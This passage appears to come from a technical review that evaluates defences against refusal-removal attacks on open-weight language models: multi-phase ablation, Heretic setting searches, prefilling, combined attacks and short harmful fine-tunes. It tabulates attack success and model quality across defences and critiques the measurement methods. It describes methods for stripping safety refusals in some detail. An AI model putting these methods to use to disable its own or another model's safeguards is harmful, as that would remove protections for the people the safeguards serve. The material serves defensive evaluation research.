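The bound doesn't cover multi-phase ablation, because it applies to one fixed matrix and each phase changes the matrix. If a developer puts everything into one decoy of strength 10, the overlap in phase 1 is at most 0.11, and the attacker removes the decoy. The remainder at that layer may consist largely of the refusal signal, so the overlap in phase 2 could be close to 1. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their count of strong decoys as a diagnostic for repeated attacks.

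The guarantee has two other gaps. First, DDO keeps its decoys at right angles to one estimated refusal direction, but the proof requires them to be at right angles to the whole refusal subspace. If refusal is a cone, some of the decoy signal may lie along refusal directions that the estimate missed, in which case an attacker who removes the decoys will also remove part of the refusal signal. Second, the bound limits an angle rather than behaviour, so using it to limit attack success requires assuming that compliance rises at most in proportion to overlap.

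### Rank-k results

Muhamed and colleagues tested the one-reader version of DDO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its ASR was 4% when they removed one singular direction and 39% when they removed 16. The theory predicts this for a decoy concentrated in one direction.

They also ran rank-k attacks on versions with one, two, four or eight tilted readers. The table shows the ASR according to one automated judge.

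| Directions removed | 1 reader | 2 readers | 4 readers | 8 readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 21% | 27% | 14% |
| 2 | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| 8 | 2% | 1% | 1% | 8% |
| 16 | 5% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Muhamed and colleagues take this to confirm the trade-off. Going from one reader to four made the model easier to attack at rank 1, and using more than one made it harder to attack at rank 16. The first effect is fairly large, although it partly reverses with eight readers. The second is a drop from 5% to 2%, or three replies in a test set of 100 prompts. The predicted weakening from spreading the decoys did not appear under standard ablation, where the ASR was 0.1% for the eight-reader version of DDO and 1.8% for the basic one.

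Between the first two rows, the ASR fell from between 10% and 27% to almost nothing, even though a rank-2 attack removes everything that a rank-1 attack removes, plus one more direction. Removing the second direction may have damaged the model so much that it could no longer give a harmful answer. The experiment has no undefended model for comparison and no quality score, so either good decoys or broken output could explain the low ASR.

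The 5% for one reader at rank 16 is also hard to reconcile with the 39% from the other test. The models differed because the single reader here was tilted, but the gap is much larger than any effect of adding readers. Until someone repeats both tests with quality scores, neither number is a reliable estimate of how well DDO withstands a rank-16 attack.

### Eight phases on Llama-3-8B

The multi-phase results are more informative because Muhamed and colleagues measured quality after every phase. Each cell below gives the ASR, then the score from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, the conversation test.

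| Phase | Undefended | Circuit Breakers | RepBend | DDO (rank 8) | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before attack | 2% / 7.89 | 32% / 7.73 | 0% / 7.69 | 6% / 7.67 | 0% / 7.37 |
| 1 | 73% / 7.47 | 0% / 5.40 | 4% / 4.00 | 0% / 7.96 | 3% / 2.46 |
| 2 | 64% / 7.23 | 32% / 7.19 | 20% / 8.29 | 10% / 7.36 | 1% / 2.72 |
| 3 | 47% / 6.79 | 75% / 7.11 | 21% / 8.20 | 28% / 7.09 | 1% / 3.17 |
| 4 | 34% / 6.40 | 72% / 7.09 | 28% / 7.82 | 29% / 6.98 | 3% / 3.66 |
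| 5 | 63% / 6.21 | 69% / 6.53 | 43% / 7.33 | 65% / 6.17 | 5% / 4.40 |
| 6 | 69% / 3.91 | 66% / 6.49 | 56% / 6.72 | 56% / 5.91 | 9% / 3.62 |
| 7 | 69% / 6.16 | 63% / 6.29 | 58% / 6.62 | 49% / 6.03 | 60% / 3.46 |
| 8 | 59% / 6.02 | 65% / 5.90 | 42% / 6.17 | 53% / 5.82 | 46% / 4.01 |

Among the defended models, the worst-case attack success rate (ASR) over eight phases ranged from 58% for RepBend to 75% for Circuit Breakers. The worst case is the right figure to report because an attacker can stop after any phase, and the ASR at the last phase can be misleading. On the undefended model, the ASR fell from 73% to 34% by phase 4 and then rose again, so removing more directions doesn't always make a model more compliant.

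The number of phases matters just as much. Testing ReFAT for only six phases would have given a worst case of 9%, but the seventh raised it to 60%. Testing Circuit Breakers for only two would have given 32%, less than half its eventual peak. Eight phases is also an arbitrary limit, and Muhamed and colleagues suggest testing with more.

Phase 1 is equivalent to standard ablation, and it left all three trained defences with an ASR of 4% or less. But their quality scores fell sharply in that phase, to 4.00 for RepBend, 5.40 for Circuit Breakers and 2.46 for ReFAT, so at least part of their apparent resistance to standard ablation came from damage to the models. In phase 2, when the attack removed more directions, the quality of RepBend and Circuit Breakers recovered and their ASRs began to climb. DDO's quality didn't drop in phase 1, so model damage can't explain its 0% ASR.

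Some of the 75% measured for Circuit Breakers may be false positives from the judge, LlamaGuard-2. It counted 32% of that model's replies as compliant before any attack, whereas the researchers got 11% when they averaged three judges in a separate test of harmful requests sent directly. Other evidence still supports the conclusion that Circuit Breakers fails when an attacker removes several directions. Brugere and colleagues report that a published attack of this kind broke the defence where removing one direction had not.

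### Damage or refusal

Removing eight directions at three points in every layer could simply damage the model, in which case a high ASR would be weak evidence that the attack had removed refusal. The Circuit Breakers model, however, still worked after losing most of its refusals. After phase 3, it had an ASR of 75% and an MT-Bench score of 7.11, only 0.6 points below its score before the attack. Damage is a much more plausible explanation for ReFAT, whose MT-Bench score never rose above 4.40 in any phase.

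Muhamed and colleagues propose counting only attacks that leave the model above a chosen quality threshold. They don't fix a threshold for these results, but the figures for each phase are enough to work out the worst case at different thresholds. The last row shows a second version of the eight-reader defence, with settings they tuned separately.

| Defence | Worst ASR, any quality | Worst ASR, MT-Bench at least 6 | Worst ASR, MT-Bench at least 7 |
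|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| RepBend | 58% | 58% | 43% |
| Circuit Breakers | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| ReFAT | 60% | No phase qualifies | No phase qualifies |
| DDO (rank 8) | 65% | 65% | 28% |
| DDO (rank 8, tuned) | 75% | 52% | 31% |

Which defence looks best depends on the quality threshold. With no threshold, RepBend has the lowest figure. At a threshold of 6, tuned DDO is ahead of RepBend, and at 7 both versions of DDO are. The tuned version's 75% comes from phase 8, where its quality score had fallen to 2.95. These comparisons are rough because the scores can jump between phases. The undefended model's score, for instance, dropped to 3.91 in phase 6 and was back at 6.16 in phase 7. Readers couldn't make these comparisons without the figures for every phase.

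ReFAT's entries are missing because this attack didn't produce a usable model, which doesn't mean that ReFAT resisted it. A less aggressive attack, such as removing directions at fewer layers or only in part, might have produced one. Heretic searches over such choices and reached an ASR of 85.3% on the same ReFAT model.

Quality scores show whether the attacked model still works, but not whether the chosen directions mattered. Testing that requires a control, and the natural one is to remove a random subspace of equal rank at the same points and measure ASR and quality again. If the model still refuses, the number of directions removed can't by itself explain the attack's success. Muhamed and colleagues report no such control with their eight-phase results. Joad and colleagues used random directions as a control, but for adding a direction to the activations. Labunets removed only single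 directions.

A random subspace would be a fairly lenient control. Llama-3-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so removing eight random directions removes on average 8/4,096, or 0.2%, of an activation's squared length. The attack picks directions along which activations differ strongly, so removing them could disturb the model much more. A stricter control would run the same eight phases on two sets of harmless prompts about different subjects. This would remove directions that the model uses heavily but that have no particular connection with refusal.

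Either control would help explain why a defence failed, but the defence would still have failed whatever the result. If removing random directions also made a defended model comply, and it still wrote well, its refusals would be fragile in general, and an attacker wouldn't need to estimate a direction.

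## Searching over settings and combining attacks

Every attack described so far requires choosing settings such as the layer, the token position, the strength of the removal and the number of directions. An evaluator who tries one combination may miss the edit that defeats the defence, while an attacker can try hundreds and keep the best. But a wide search can exaggerate how well an attack works. The best of many noisy results tends to look better than it is, and some scoring methods combine the successes of many edited models as if one model had achieved them all.

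### What 200 trials found

Muhamed and colleagues compared standard ablation with the automated search tool Heretic on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In each trial, Heretic uses earlier results to choose a direction and how strongly to remove it at each layer. For Heretic, the table gives the ASR of the most successful of 200 trials, so each figure describes a single edited model.

| Defence | Standard ablation | Heretic, best of 200 trials |
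|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| Circuit Breakers | 1.1% | 24.0% |
| LAT | 6.8% | 82.3% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 85.3% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 1.3% |
| Triplet | 18.1% | 0.0%* |
| Triplet-Adv | 7.7% | 30.0%* |
| DDO | 1.8% | 18.0% |
| DDO with debiasing | 1.0% | 22.3% |

Triplet and Triplet-Adv are trained defences that reshape the model's internal representations. Debiasing is an extra edit that reduces DDO's refusals of harmless requests. An asterisk means the chosen edit noticeably damaged the model's output.

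LAT and ReFAT looked strong under standard ablation but did little better than no defence once the attacker could search over settings. A simple weight edit could still remove refusal from both models, but standard ablation had used the wrong settings.

Part of any such rise is luck, because the Heretic column takes the best of 200 results and the other column averages four tests. Suppose every edited DDO model really had an ASR of 1.8%, and the evaluator measured each one on 100 fresh prompts. The highest of 200 measurements would probably be 6% or 7%. Luck therefore can't explain DDO's 18%, let alone the figures above 80%, but it could easily produce a gap of a few points between two defences. Evaluators can correct for this by choosing the best edit on one set of prompts and measuring its ASR on another.

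RepBend and Triplet did better under the search than under the simpler attack. The same result is a warning sign in tests of image classifiers, because an attack with more freedom should not do worse. The simpler attack is a version of standard ablation that removes a separate direction from the activations at every layer. Heretic's options don't include it, since Heretic edits only the weights through which attention and the MLP write to the residual stream. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that RepBend's training spreads refusal across many parameters, making it harder to remove by editing weights. That may be right, but an attacker can use either method, so the relevant figures from this table are 4.8% for RepBend and 18.1% for Triplet. RepBend's ASR reached 58% under multi-phase ablation.

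The researchers marked an edit by Heretic as damaging when it changed the model's word probabilities on harmless prompts by more than a set amount. An unmarked result, such as ReFAT's 85.3%, therefore comes from a model whose ordinary behaviour had not shifted very far. Its answers may still have got worse, because the researchers did not measure conversation quality or knowledge after the edits.

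### No attack is strongest everywhere

Brugere and colleagues ran five attacks on every defence they evaluated and gave Heretic 200 trials. The table shows harm scores averaged over eight models, or seven for AMRA.

| Defence | Standard ablation | Affine concept editing | Self-organising map | Heretic | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.455 | 0.462 | 0.418 | 0.820 | 0.339 |
| INSEP | 0.080 | 0.104 | 0.113 | 0.081 | 0.036 |
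| AMRA | 0.126 | 0.137 | 0.132 | 0.215 | 0.200 |
| LAT | 0.436 | 0.043 | 0.139 | 0.506 | 0.003 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.281 | 0.286 | 0.242 | 0.571 | 0.161 |
| ART | 0.368 | 0.386 | 0.351 | 0.371 | 0.286 |
| Booster | 0.353 | 0.387 | 0.229 | 0.645 | 0.273 |
| ReFAT | 0.643 | 0.563 | 0.518 | 0.704 | 0.503 |

Heretic has the highest average in six of the eight rows, but affine concept editing is slightly ahead on ART and the self-organising-map attack on INSEP. The ranking of the defences also depends on the attack. LAT has the lowest harm score under affine concept editing, but is barely better than no defence under standard ablation.

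Some individual models show larger reversals than the averages do. On the undefended 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, standard ablation reached a harm score of 0.097 and Heretic reached 0.840. With ART applied, standard ablation reached 0.518 and Heretic 0.033. A developer who tested only with Heretic, because it worked best on the original model, would have concluded that ART was an almost complete defence against ablation.

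Brugere and colleagues measured how well the ranking of the five attacks agreed across models, to see whether results on one model could guide the choice of attack on another. Their statistic is 1 when the ranking is always the same and near 0 when there is no agreement. It was about 0.6 for undefended models, INSEP and Circuit Breakers, and 0.79 for LAT. For ART and AMRA it was 0.12 and 0.04, which is indistinguishable from chance. An evaluator testing ART or AMRA on a new model therefore has no good way to predict which attack will work best and has to run several.

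Standard ablation was a weak attack on some models even without a defence. On the undefended Gemma-2-2B, it reached a harm score of 0.121, compared with 0.847 for Heretic.

Heretic took between 4 and 21 times as long as standard ablation in these experiments. Its results may also vary between runs. The paper gives Heretic harm scores of 0.847 and 0.678 on the undefended Qwen2.5-7B in two comparisons, while the other four attacks have the same scores in both. A developer who runs one search and gets a low score should repeat the search before claiming that the defence worked.

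Developers can run into a similar problem when they search for the best settings for a defence. In the 100-setting search for Circuit Breakers on Qwen2.5-7B, Brugere and colleagues selected settings partly by harm under affine concept editing and prefilling. The version with the best composite score brought harm below 0.02 under both. Harm under standard ablation, which was not used in the selection, was still 0.824, slightly higher than on the undefended model. The settings had been fitted to the attacks in the search, and their protection did not extend to standard ablation, even though it removes the same direction as affine concept editing.

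### Defences built to resist fine-tuning

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo and colleagues ask whether an attacker needs a long search, or any training, to get past defences designed for a different threat. They test ablation and prefilling against TAR and SEAM, which are meant to stop people restoring harmful behaviour by fine-tuning.

At each training step in TAR (tampering attack resistance), developers simulate several steps of harmful fine-tuning on the current model and measure how strongly the resulting model prefers a harmful reply to a refusal. They then adjust the weights from before the simulated fine-tuning so that the same fine-tuning would leave the model more likely to refuse. Another part of the training objective keeps the model's answers and activations on ordinary text close to those of the starting model.

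SEAM is designed to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Fine-tuning follows a gradient, which measures how changing each weight would affect the error on the training examples. SEAM trains the model to lower the cosine similarity between the gradient for harmful replies, g_h, and the gradient for ordinary replies, g_o.

At a similarity of −1, the two gradients point in opposite directions, so any change that improves harmful replies worsens ordinary ones. Suppose the gradient is g_h = (1, 0) for harmful replies and g_o = (−0.8, 0.6) for ordinary ones, giving a similarity of −0.8. If an attacker moves the weights by (−0.1, 0) to reduce the error on harmful replies, the error on ordinary replies rises by about 0.08. SEAM also trains the model to produce harmful replies less often and to keep refusing.

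Ablation doesn't follow either gradient, so neither defence directly guards against it. Kuo and colleagues argue that such defences are designed for an attacker who must teach the model something harmful, even though pretrained models already contain much of the relevant knowledge. The attacker may therefore only need to stop the model from refusing.

They trained their own TAR and SEAM versions of several small models. For each one, they re-extracted a direction at every layer and edited one layer at a time, at three strengths. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, which gives 96 edited models. For prefilling, they used one fixed, untuned opening. They also applied prefilling to the ablated models. The ASRs for Llama-3.1-8B on three public sets of harmful prompts were as follows.

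| Prompts | Defence | No attack | Prefilling | Ablation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |
| AdvBench | None | 5% | 10% | 97% | 99% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% | 88% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% | 43% |
| HarmBench | None | 7% | 11% | 97% | 98% |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% | 87% |
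| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% | 38% |

SEAM gave little protection against ablation on any of the three sets. TAR seems to have done much better, but there are several reasons to doubt how much better.

The paper's results for TAR are inconsistent. One set gives the full search an ASR of 62% on AdvBench and 33% on HarmBench, but a second set, on smaller search budgets, lists the same full search at 68% and 77%. The higher HarmBench figure is more plausible, because trying just five of the 96 edits, picked at random, reached 52%. The paper reports results for the combined attacks only alongside the lower figures, so the apparent drop from 62% to 43% on AdvBench may not be real.

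TAR's score also depends heavily on the test. In a later experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, Kuo and colleagues used a different judge and a held-out part of BeaverTails. The ASR for ablation against TAR was 83%, compared with 26% in the main results. Against SEAM, it was 98%.

TAR also reduced the model's MMLU score to 47.4%, compared with 63.0% for SEAM and 68.0% for the undefended model. A model that has lost that much knowledge may write less convincing harmful answers even when it tries to comply, which would lower its ASR without making it more likely to refuse. Kuo and colleagues offer another explanation. When they plotted the activations of the ablated models in two dimensions, harmful and harmless prompts were furthest apart in TAR, then SEAM, then the undefended model, which matches the order of resistance. But this compares only three models, and the INSEP experiments showed that a direction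 can separate the two kinds of prompt without controlling refusal.

### Ninety-six attempts at each prompt

For ablation, Kuo and colleagues count a prompt as a success if at least one of the 96 edited models complied with it, a method known as best-of-N. The ablation figures therefore don't describe any single edited model.

Suppose an attacker makes three edited models and tries ten prompts. One model complies with prompts 1 to 4, another with 3 to 6, and the last with 5 to 8. Each model has an ASR of 40%, but the best-of-three figure is 80%. The gap can be much larger with 96 models. If each complied with a random 2% of prompts, independently of the others, the best-of-96 figure would be about 86% (1 − 0.98⁹⁶).

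In practice the edits' successes overlap. A randomly chosen edit of the SEAM model had an ASR of 4% on BeaverTails. If the edits were independent, the best-of-96 ASR would be 98%, but it was actually 73%. Allowing many attempts still raises the ASR well above that of a single edit, so a best-of-n figure needs a label with the number of attempts.

Best-of-N also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of safe replies as harmful, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly mark at least one of 96 safe replies for 62% of prompts. The real effect is probably smaller, because the edited models' replies are likely to be similar. An evaluator could measure the effect by making 96 edits with random directions and counting successes in the same way. The 2% for SEAM without an attack is not an adequate comparison, because it allows only one attempt per prompt.

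Best-of-N is still the right measure for some attackers. Someone who wants an answer to one request can send it to 96 edited models and read the replies. Kuo and colleagues point out that studies of other attacks often allow repeated attempts too. But someone who uploads an edited model for others to download has to choose one, and its users get only that model's ASR.

To answer the objection that the full search overstates the attack, the researchers also tested smaller budgets, choosing edits either at random or by how well they worked on a separate validation set of prompts. The relevant result for an uploaded model is the one for a single edit chosen by validation.

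| Defence and prompts | One random edit | One chosen edit | Five chosen edits | Ten chosen edits | All 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM, BeaverTails | 4% | 58% | 69% | 70% | 73% |
| SEAM, AdvBench | 4% | 84% | 95% | 96% | 96% |
| SEAM, HarmBench | 5% | 8% | 90% | 93% | 93% |
| TAR, BeaverTails | 5% | 6% | 14% | 15% | 26% |
| TAR, AdvBench | 13% | 30% | 47% | 52% | 68% |
| TAR, HarmBench | 30% | 40% | 56% | 61% | 77% |

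The objection mostly fails for SEAM. On BeaverTails and AdvBench, one well-chosen edit reached about 80% or more of the full figure. The 8% on HarmBench doesn't fit the other two results, and could come from an unlucky choice of edit or an error in the paper. Four more edits raised it to 90%, so effective edits were easy to find.

The objection is much stronger for TAR. The edit that did best on the validation set raised the ASR on BeaverTails only from 5% without an attack to 6%, so almost all of the 26% headline figure comes from allowing 96 attempts. On AdvBench, though, a single chosen edit still raised the ASR from 4% to 30%.

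Random search was far less efficient. Twenty random edits recovered about two-thirds of the full figure on the 8B models, while ten chosen ones recovered 85%. Kuo and colleagues conclude that the budget doesn't need to grow with model size, because 20 random edits recovered similar shares at 1B and 8B. But 20 edits recovered only about 43% at 3B, which fits that conclusion poorly.

The researchers measured harm to ordinary abilities with one preselected edit applied to every request. That edit lowered the MMLU score by 1 point on the undefended model and 1.5 on SEAM, and raised it by 1 on TAR. An attacker can therefore ablate these models without much loss of knowledge, but some of the 96 edits behind the headline ASR may have done more damage.

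### Setting a fair budget

These results suggest that increasing the search budget and checking whether the ASR levels off is better than choosing a round number. For SEAM on BeaverTails, going from five chosen edits to all 96 added only 4 percentage points, so a longer search over the same options would be unlikely to change the conclusion. For TAR on the same prompts, the ASR nearly doubled over that range and was still rising. An ASR measured only at 200 Heretic trials can't show whether it has levelled off or is still rising.

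Muhamed and colleagues describe the attacker's decision in terms of costs and benefits. In their model, the attacker's payoff is

ASR − λ × (shortfall in quality) − cost of the attack

The shortfall is how far the model's quality score falls below the lowest score the attacker will accept, and λ is the weight the attacker gives to it. Suppose the attacker will accept a score of at least 6, and one more round of ablation would raise the ASR from 40% to 50% but lower the quality score from 6.5 to 5.5. If λ is 0.3, the quality penalty is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, which outweighs the gain of 0.10 even if the extra round adds no other penalty.

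An attacker who shares the edited model can bring the cost per user close to zero, so a fair test can allow a long search despite the cost term. The winning edit must leave the model usable, and the evaluator must measure it on new prompts. The evaluator should also run the same search on the undefended model, or the comparison will partly measure the extra search effort.

### When two attacks interfere

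The search can also include combinations of attacks, since a model might resist ablation and prefilling separately but not together. Ablation weakens the signal that leads the model to refuse, but enough may remain for it to open with a refusal. Prefilling supplies the first few words of the response, where refusals usually begin, but the model may still refuse afterwards. When the attacks are combined, the response starts past the point where the model usually refuses, and the signal that could make it refuse later is weaker.

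The results for the 3B version of SEAM fit this account. On BeaverTails, the ASR was 41% with ablation, 20% with prefilling and 80% with both. Running the two attacks separately and counting a success by either would have given an ASR of at most 61%, even if they had succeeded on entirely different prompts. So for at least 19% of the prompts, the combined attack succeeded but neither attack did alone.

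The table applies the same reasoning to other results from Kuo and colleagues. Under "either attack", a prompt counts as a success if ablation or prefilling works on its own. The lower limit assumes that the two attacks' successes overlap as much as possible, and the upper limit assumes that they don't overlap.

| Model and prompts | Ablation | Prefilling | Either attack | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
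| SEAM, Llama 3B, BeaverTails | 41% | 20% | 41–61% | 80% |
| SEAM, Qwen, BeaverTails | 16% | 34% | 34–50% | 63% |
| Undefended, Llama 3B, BeaverTails | 59% | 37% | 59–96% | 89% |
| SEAM, Gemma, BeaverTails | 80% | 16% | 80–96% | 76% |
| SEAM, Llama 8B, AdvBench | 96% | 7% | 96–100% | 88% |

The last two rows show the opposite effect. On AdvBench, adding prefilling lowered the ASR for SEAM from 96% to 88%, so at least 8% of the prompts worked with ablation alone but failed with the two combined.

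Attacks can interfere with each other because each changes the conditions under which the other operates. An ablated model that would have answered directly may give a vague or irrelevant reply if it has to continue from a fixed opening that doesn't suit the request. The opening also means that the model starts generating several words into the reply, whereas the attacker estimated the refusal direction at the last token of the prompt. An edit that prevents refusal at that token may work less well later in the text. Too much intervention can also damage the text.

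Kuo and colleagues did not test which explanation is right, but some of their results suggest that the prefilled opening fit poorly. Prefilling alone slightly lowered the ASR on several models, including the undefended Qwen, where it fell from 30% to 27%, and ablation can't have caused those drops. An evaluator could take the prompts where ablation alone worked but the combined attack failed, and read the failed replies to see whether the model refused, drifted off the subject or broke down.

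Combining two attacks can therefore do worse than using the better attack alone, whereas an attacker who can choose ablation, prefilling or both never does worse than with ablation alone. Evaluators who report only the combination may understate the danger, as they would for SEAM on AdvBench. Those who only test each attack separately may miss a weakness like the one in the 3B model. Brugere and colleagues ran prefilling without editing the weights, so their low scores for INSEP don't show how well it would withstand both attacks together.

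Developers can train against prefilling. Brugere and colleagues added examples to ReFAT's training on Qwen2.5-7B in which the model refuses after an agreeable opening. This reduced harm under prefilling from 0.532 to 0.199, still about twice the undefended model's 0.101.

### Training against simulated ablation

ART, the defence that Kuo and colleagues propose, trains a model against simulated ablation, much as TAR trains one against simulated fine-tuning. During training, they estimate a refusal direction at every layer and find the layer where removing it makes harmful replies most likely. They ablate the model there and calculate the weight change that would make harmful replies less likely again. They then apply that change to the unablated weights. A second loss term keeps the model refusing when nobody has attacked it. Developers can use ART alone or add it to another defence.

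On Gemma-3-1B, the researchers measured these ASRs on BeaverTails, before and after adding ART.

| Starting defence | Prefilling | Ablation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% → 5% | 93% → 49% | 96% → 67% |
| SEAM | 16% → 2% | 80% → 64% | 76% → 68% |
| TAR | 4% → 1% | 76% → 55% | 66% → 56% |

The paper's abstract summarises the reductions as 10% to 20%, but individual results range from 3 to 44 percentage points. The largest reduction came from using ART alone. Even then, ablation still worked on about half the prompts, and adding prefilling raised the ASR to 67%. ART alone also increased the model's refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 11%.

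On Llama-3.1-8B, ART alone lowered ablation's attack success rate from 99% to 65%. Combining ART with TAR gave 67%, so TAR added no protection against ablation, but the combination resisted harmful fine-tuning better than ART alone.

The attack used to test ART closely resembles the one simulated in its training. Brugere and colleagues tested ART more independently on eight models. It cut average harm from 0.820 to 0.371 under Heretic, but only from 0.455 to 0.368 under standard ablation. These results may understate ART's effect, because they trained a small adapter instead of all the weights and found that the published learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was too low for it. They corrected the rate on only two models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B.

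On Llama-3.2-1B, the corrected version kept harm at or below 0.07 under all five attacks, but only 67% of its replies answered the question directly. The phrase list had missed 163 evasive replies. The researchers followed up on these by asking the model to continue or repeating the request, to test whether it would then help. None of the new replies gave a harmful answer, and 159 repeated the same evasion word for word.

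On Qwen2.5-7B, the corrected version lowered harm under standard ablation from 0.801 to 0.160. Harm under Heretic still reached 0.598, and harm under prefilling rose from 0.101 to 0.302.

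## Small harmful fine-tunes

Most of the defences covered so far try to stop an attacker from finding the refusal direction or gaining anything by removing it. An attacker who fine-tunes the model doesn't need the direction. A short training run on examples of compliance with harmful requests is often enough to make compliance the likely response.

### Why training needs no direction

At each training step, the software calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the probability of the compliant reply, then adjusts the weights to raise that probability. Whatever makes the model refuse lowers the probability, so these adjustments act on it wherever it is in the network. The attacker doesn't have to know which layer, token or direction matters.

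Suppose a model refuses whenever this score is above zero:

s = a·u + b·v + c

Here u and v are two internal signals that equal 1 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones, and a, b and c are weights. If a = b = 3 and c = −2, a harmful prompt scores 4 and the model refuses. An attacker who finds and removes u lowers the score to 1, so the model still refuses, and v works as a defence against this attack.

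Training changes the weights instead of the signals. On a harmful prompt, all three weights affect the score equally, so each step lowers them all by the same amount, say 0.5. The score then falls by 1.5 per step, and three steps take it from 4 to −0.5. The model now complies, although both signals are intact and the attacker never learned what they were.

Real networks are far more complicated, but the example shows why a defence against ablation gives no reason to expect protection against harmful fine-tuning. DDO makes the difference in means point in the wrong direction, INSEP shrinks it, and ReFAT and ART teach the model to refuse without relying on a single direction. Fine-tuning never computes a difference in means, and it can weaken a backup route to refusal as easily as the main one. A defence against fine-tuning also gives no reason to expect protection against ablation, as SEAM's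 failure against ablation showed.

A defence could still slow training down by accident, and only an experiment can show whether it does.

### One hundred steps on Llama-3.2-1B

Brugere and colleagues fine-tuned the undefended Llama-3.2-1B and seven defended versions on harmful data for 100 steps, then compared the harm scores with those from the worst ablation attack on each model. The figures cover three random seeds.

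| Defence | Harm under the worst ablation attack | Harm after 100 steps of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.832 | 0.727 |
| LAT | 0.004 | 0.790 |
| ART | 0.049 | 0.762 |
| INSEP | 0.146 | 0.717 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.286 | 0.705 |
| AMRA | 0.527 | 0.716 |
| ReFAT | 0.637 | 0.769 |
| Booster | 0.701 | 0.759 |

After fine-tuning, the seven defended models score between 0.705 and 0.790, and four of them are more harmful than the model with no defence. After ablation, the same seven score between 0.004 and 0.701. The reported ablation range of 0.83 includes the undefended model. The 0.004 is from the LAT model, which also refused every harmless request under ablation. Without LAT, the range is about 0.65.

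The LAT model refused every request under ablation, but after 100 steps of fine-tuning it was the most harmful of the eight models. It had therefore kept its ability to write harmful replies, and its blanket refusal gave little protection against training.

Defences that resisted ablation didn't generally resist fine-tuning. LAT and ART have the two lowest scores under ablation but two of the three highest after fine-tuning. Even Booster, a defence against harmful fine-tuning, scored slightly higher than the undefended model, although Brugere and colleagues used its published settings without tuning them for this model.

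Small differences in the last column, such as Circuit Breakers scoring 0.022 below the undefended model, mean little because the comparison doesn't show how much scores vary between seeds.

The scores may also be similar because they were close to a ceiling. When Hossain and colleagues tuned their attacks on a Llama chat model of the same size, the malicious ones averaged 0.74 on a similar automated evaluator. The undefended model scored almost the same, 0.727, so 100 steps may already do about as much damage as this kind of training can do to such a small model. If every model reached the ceiling, the test can't show whether some took longer to get there.

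### What authors may claim from this result

Brugere and colleagues conclude that harmful fine-tuning "fails to differentiate defenses" and leave it out of their main evaluation. This is reasonable for ranking defences against ablation, because a test on which every model scores about the same can't change the ranking.

The same numbers can also be read as showing that every defence failed. A company deciding whether to rely on INSEP for an open-weight release needs to know this more than whether INSEP beats ART.

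The researchers' exposure score, which is their composite score calculated with the worst harm instead of the average, shows how much the omission matters. On Llama-3.2-1B, INSEP scores 0.780 and the undefended model 0.158. If the fine-tune counted as one of the attacks, INSEP's worst harm score would rise from 0.146 to 0.717, and its exposure score would fall to

(1 − 0.717) × 0.913 × 1 ≈ 0.26

By the same calculation, Circuit Breakers would score 0.27 and AMRA 0.26, so INSEP would lose its lead. The undefended model would stay at 0.158, because Heretic already does more harm to it than the fine-tune does. INSEP's remaining advantage over the undefended model comes mostly from that model's weakness to Heretic, and very little from any resistance to training.

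On their reading, Brugere and colleagues can claim that INSEP resists the ablation attacks they ran, and does so better than six other defences under the same conditions. They can't call the model tamper-resistant or suggest that its refusals will survive release. They mostly keep within these limits, since they present INSEP only as a defence against abliteration.

The fine-tuning results are in an appendix, while in the main text the researchers say only that they do not evaluate harmful fine-tuning. Someone who reads only the main text will think INSEP's resistance to fine-tuning is unknown, when a brief test found no resistance.

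The opposing reading supports only the claim that none of the seven defences noticeably reduced the harm from 100 steps of training on one small model. It doesn't show that they would all fail equally after 10 steps or on a larger model, or that the ablation results are worthless against people who use only automated ablation tools.

The two claims are compatible. An author can defend omitting the fine-tune from a ranking, but not from the summary that a buyer will read.

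### Tuned attacks on 21 models

One fixed fine-tune on one model is weak evidence. Hossain and colleagues tested fine-tuning much more thoroughly with TamperBench, a public toolkit for running and scoring tampering attacks. Their main experiment covers 21 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five are defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with weights released by each defence's developers.

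Of the nine attacks, six fine-tune the model on harmful data, two fine-tune it on harmless text, and one alters its internal representations without changing any weights. For each fine-tuning attack, the reported score is the highest from 40 trials within the 10% limit on lost capability. The attack on representations takes seven to eight times as much compute to run, so it uses fixed settings.

They summarise each model with two numbers. The highest harm score from any attack measures the worst case. The average score over the malicious attacks suggests how hard it would be for an attacker to find one that works.

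The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had worst-case scores of 0.86 to 0.90 and malicious averages of 0.82 to 0.85, so an attacker who picked one of these attacks at random would do nearly as well as one who picked the best. In smaller follow-up tests, harmful fine-tuning brought Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, so the larger models were no safer.

ReFAT matters most here because it had resisted standard ablation well on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its protection did not survive malicious tampering in TamperBench, where the ReFAT version of that model refused only about 9% to 13% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for the undefended version.

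Circuit Breakers, LAT and CRL had refusal rates in the same range. CRL, a defence that pulls the representations of harmful prompts together, had a malicious average of 0.85, the same as the undefended model's.

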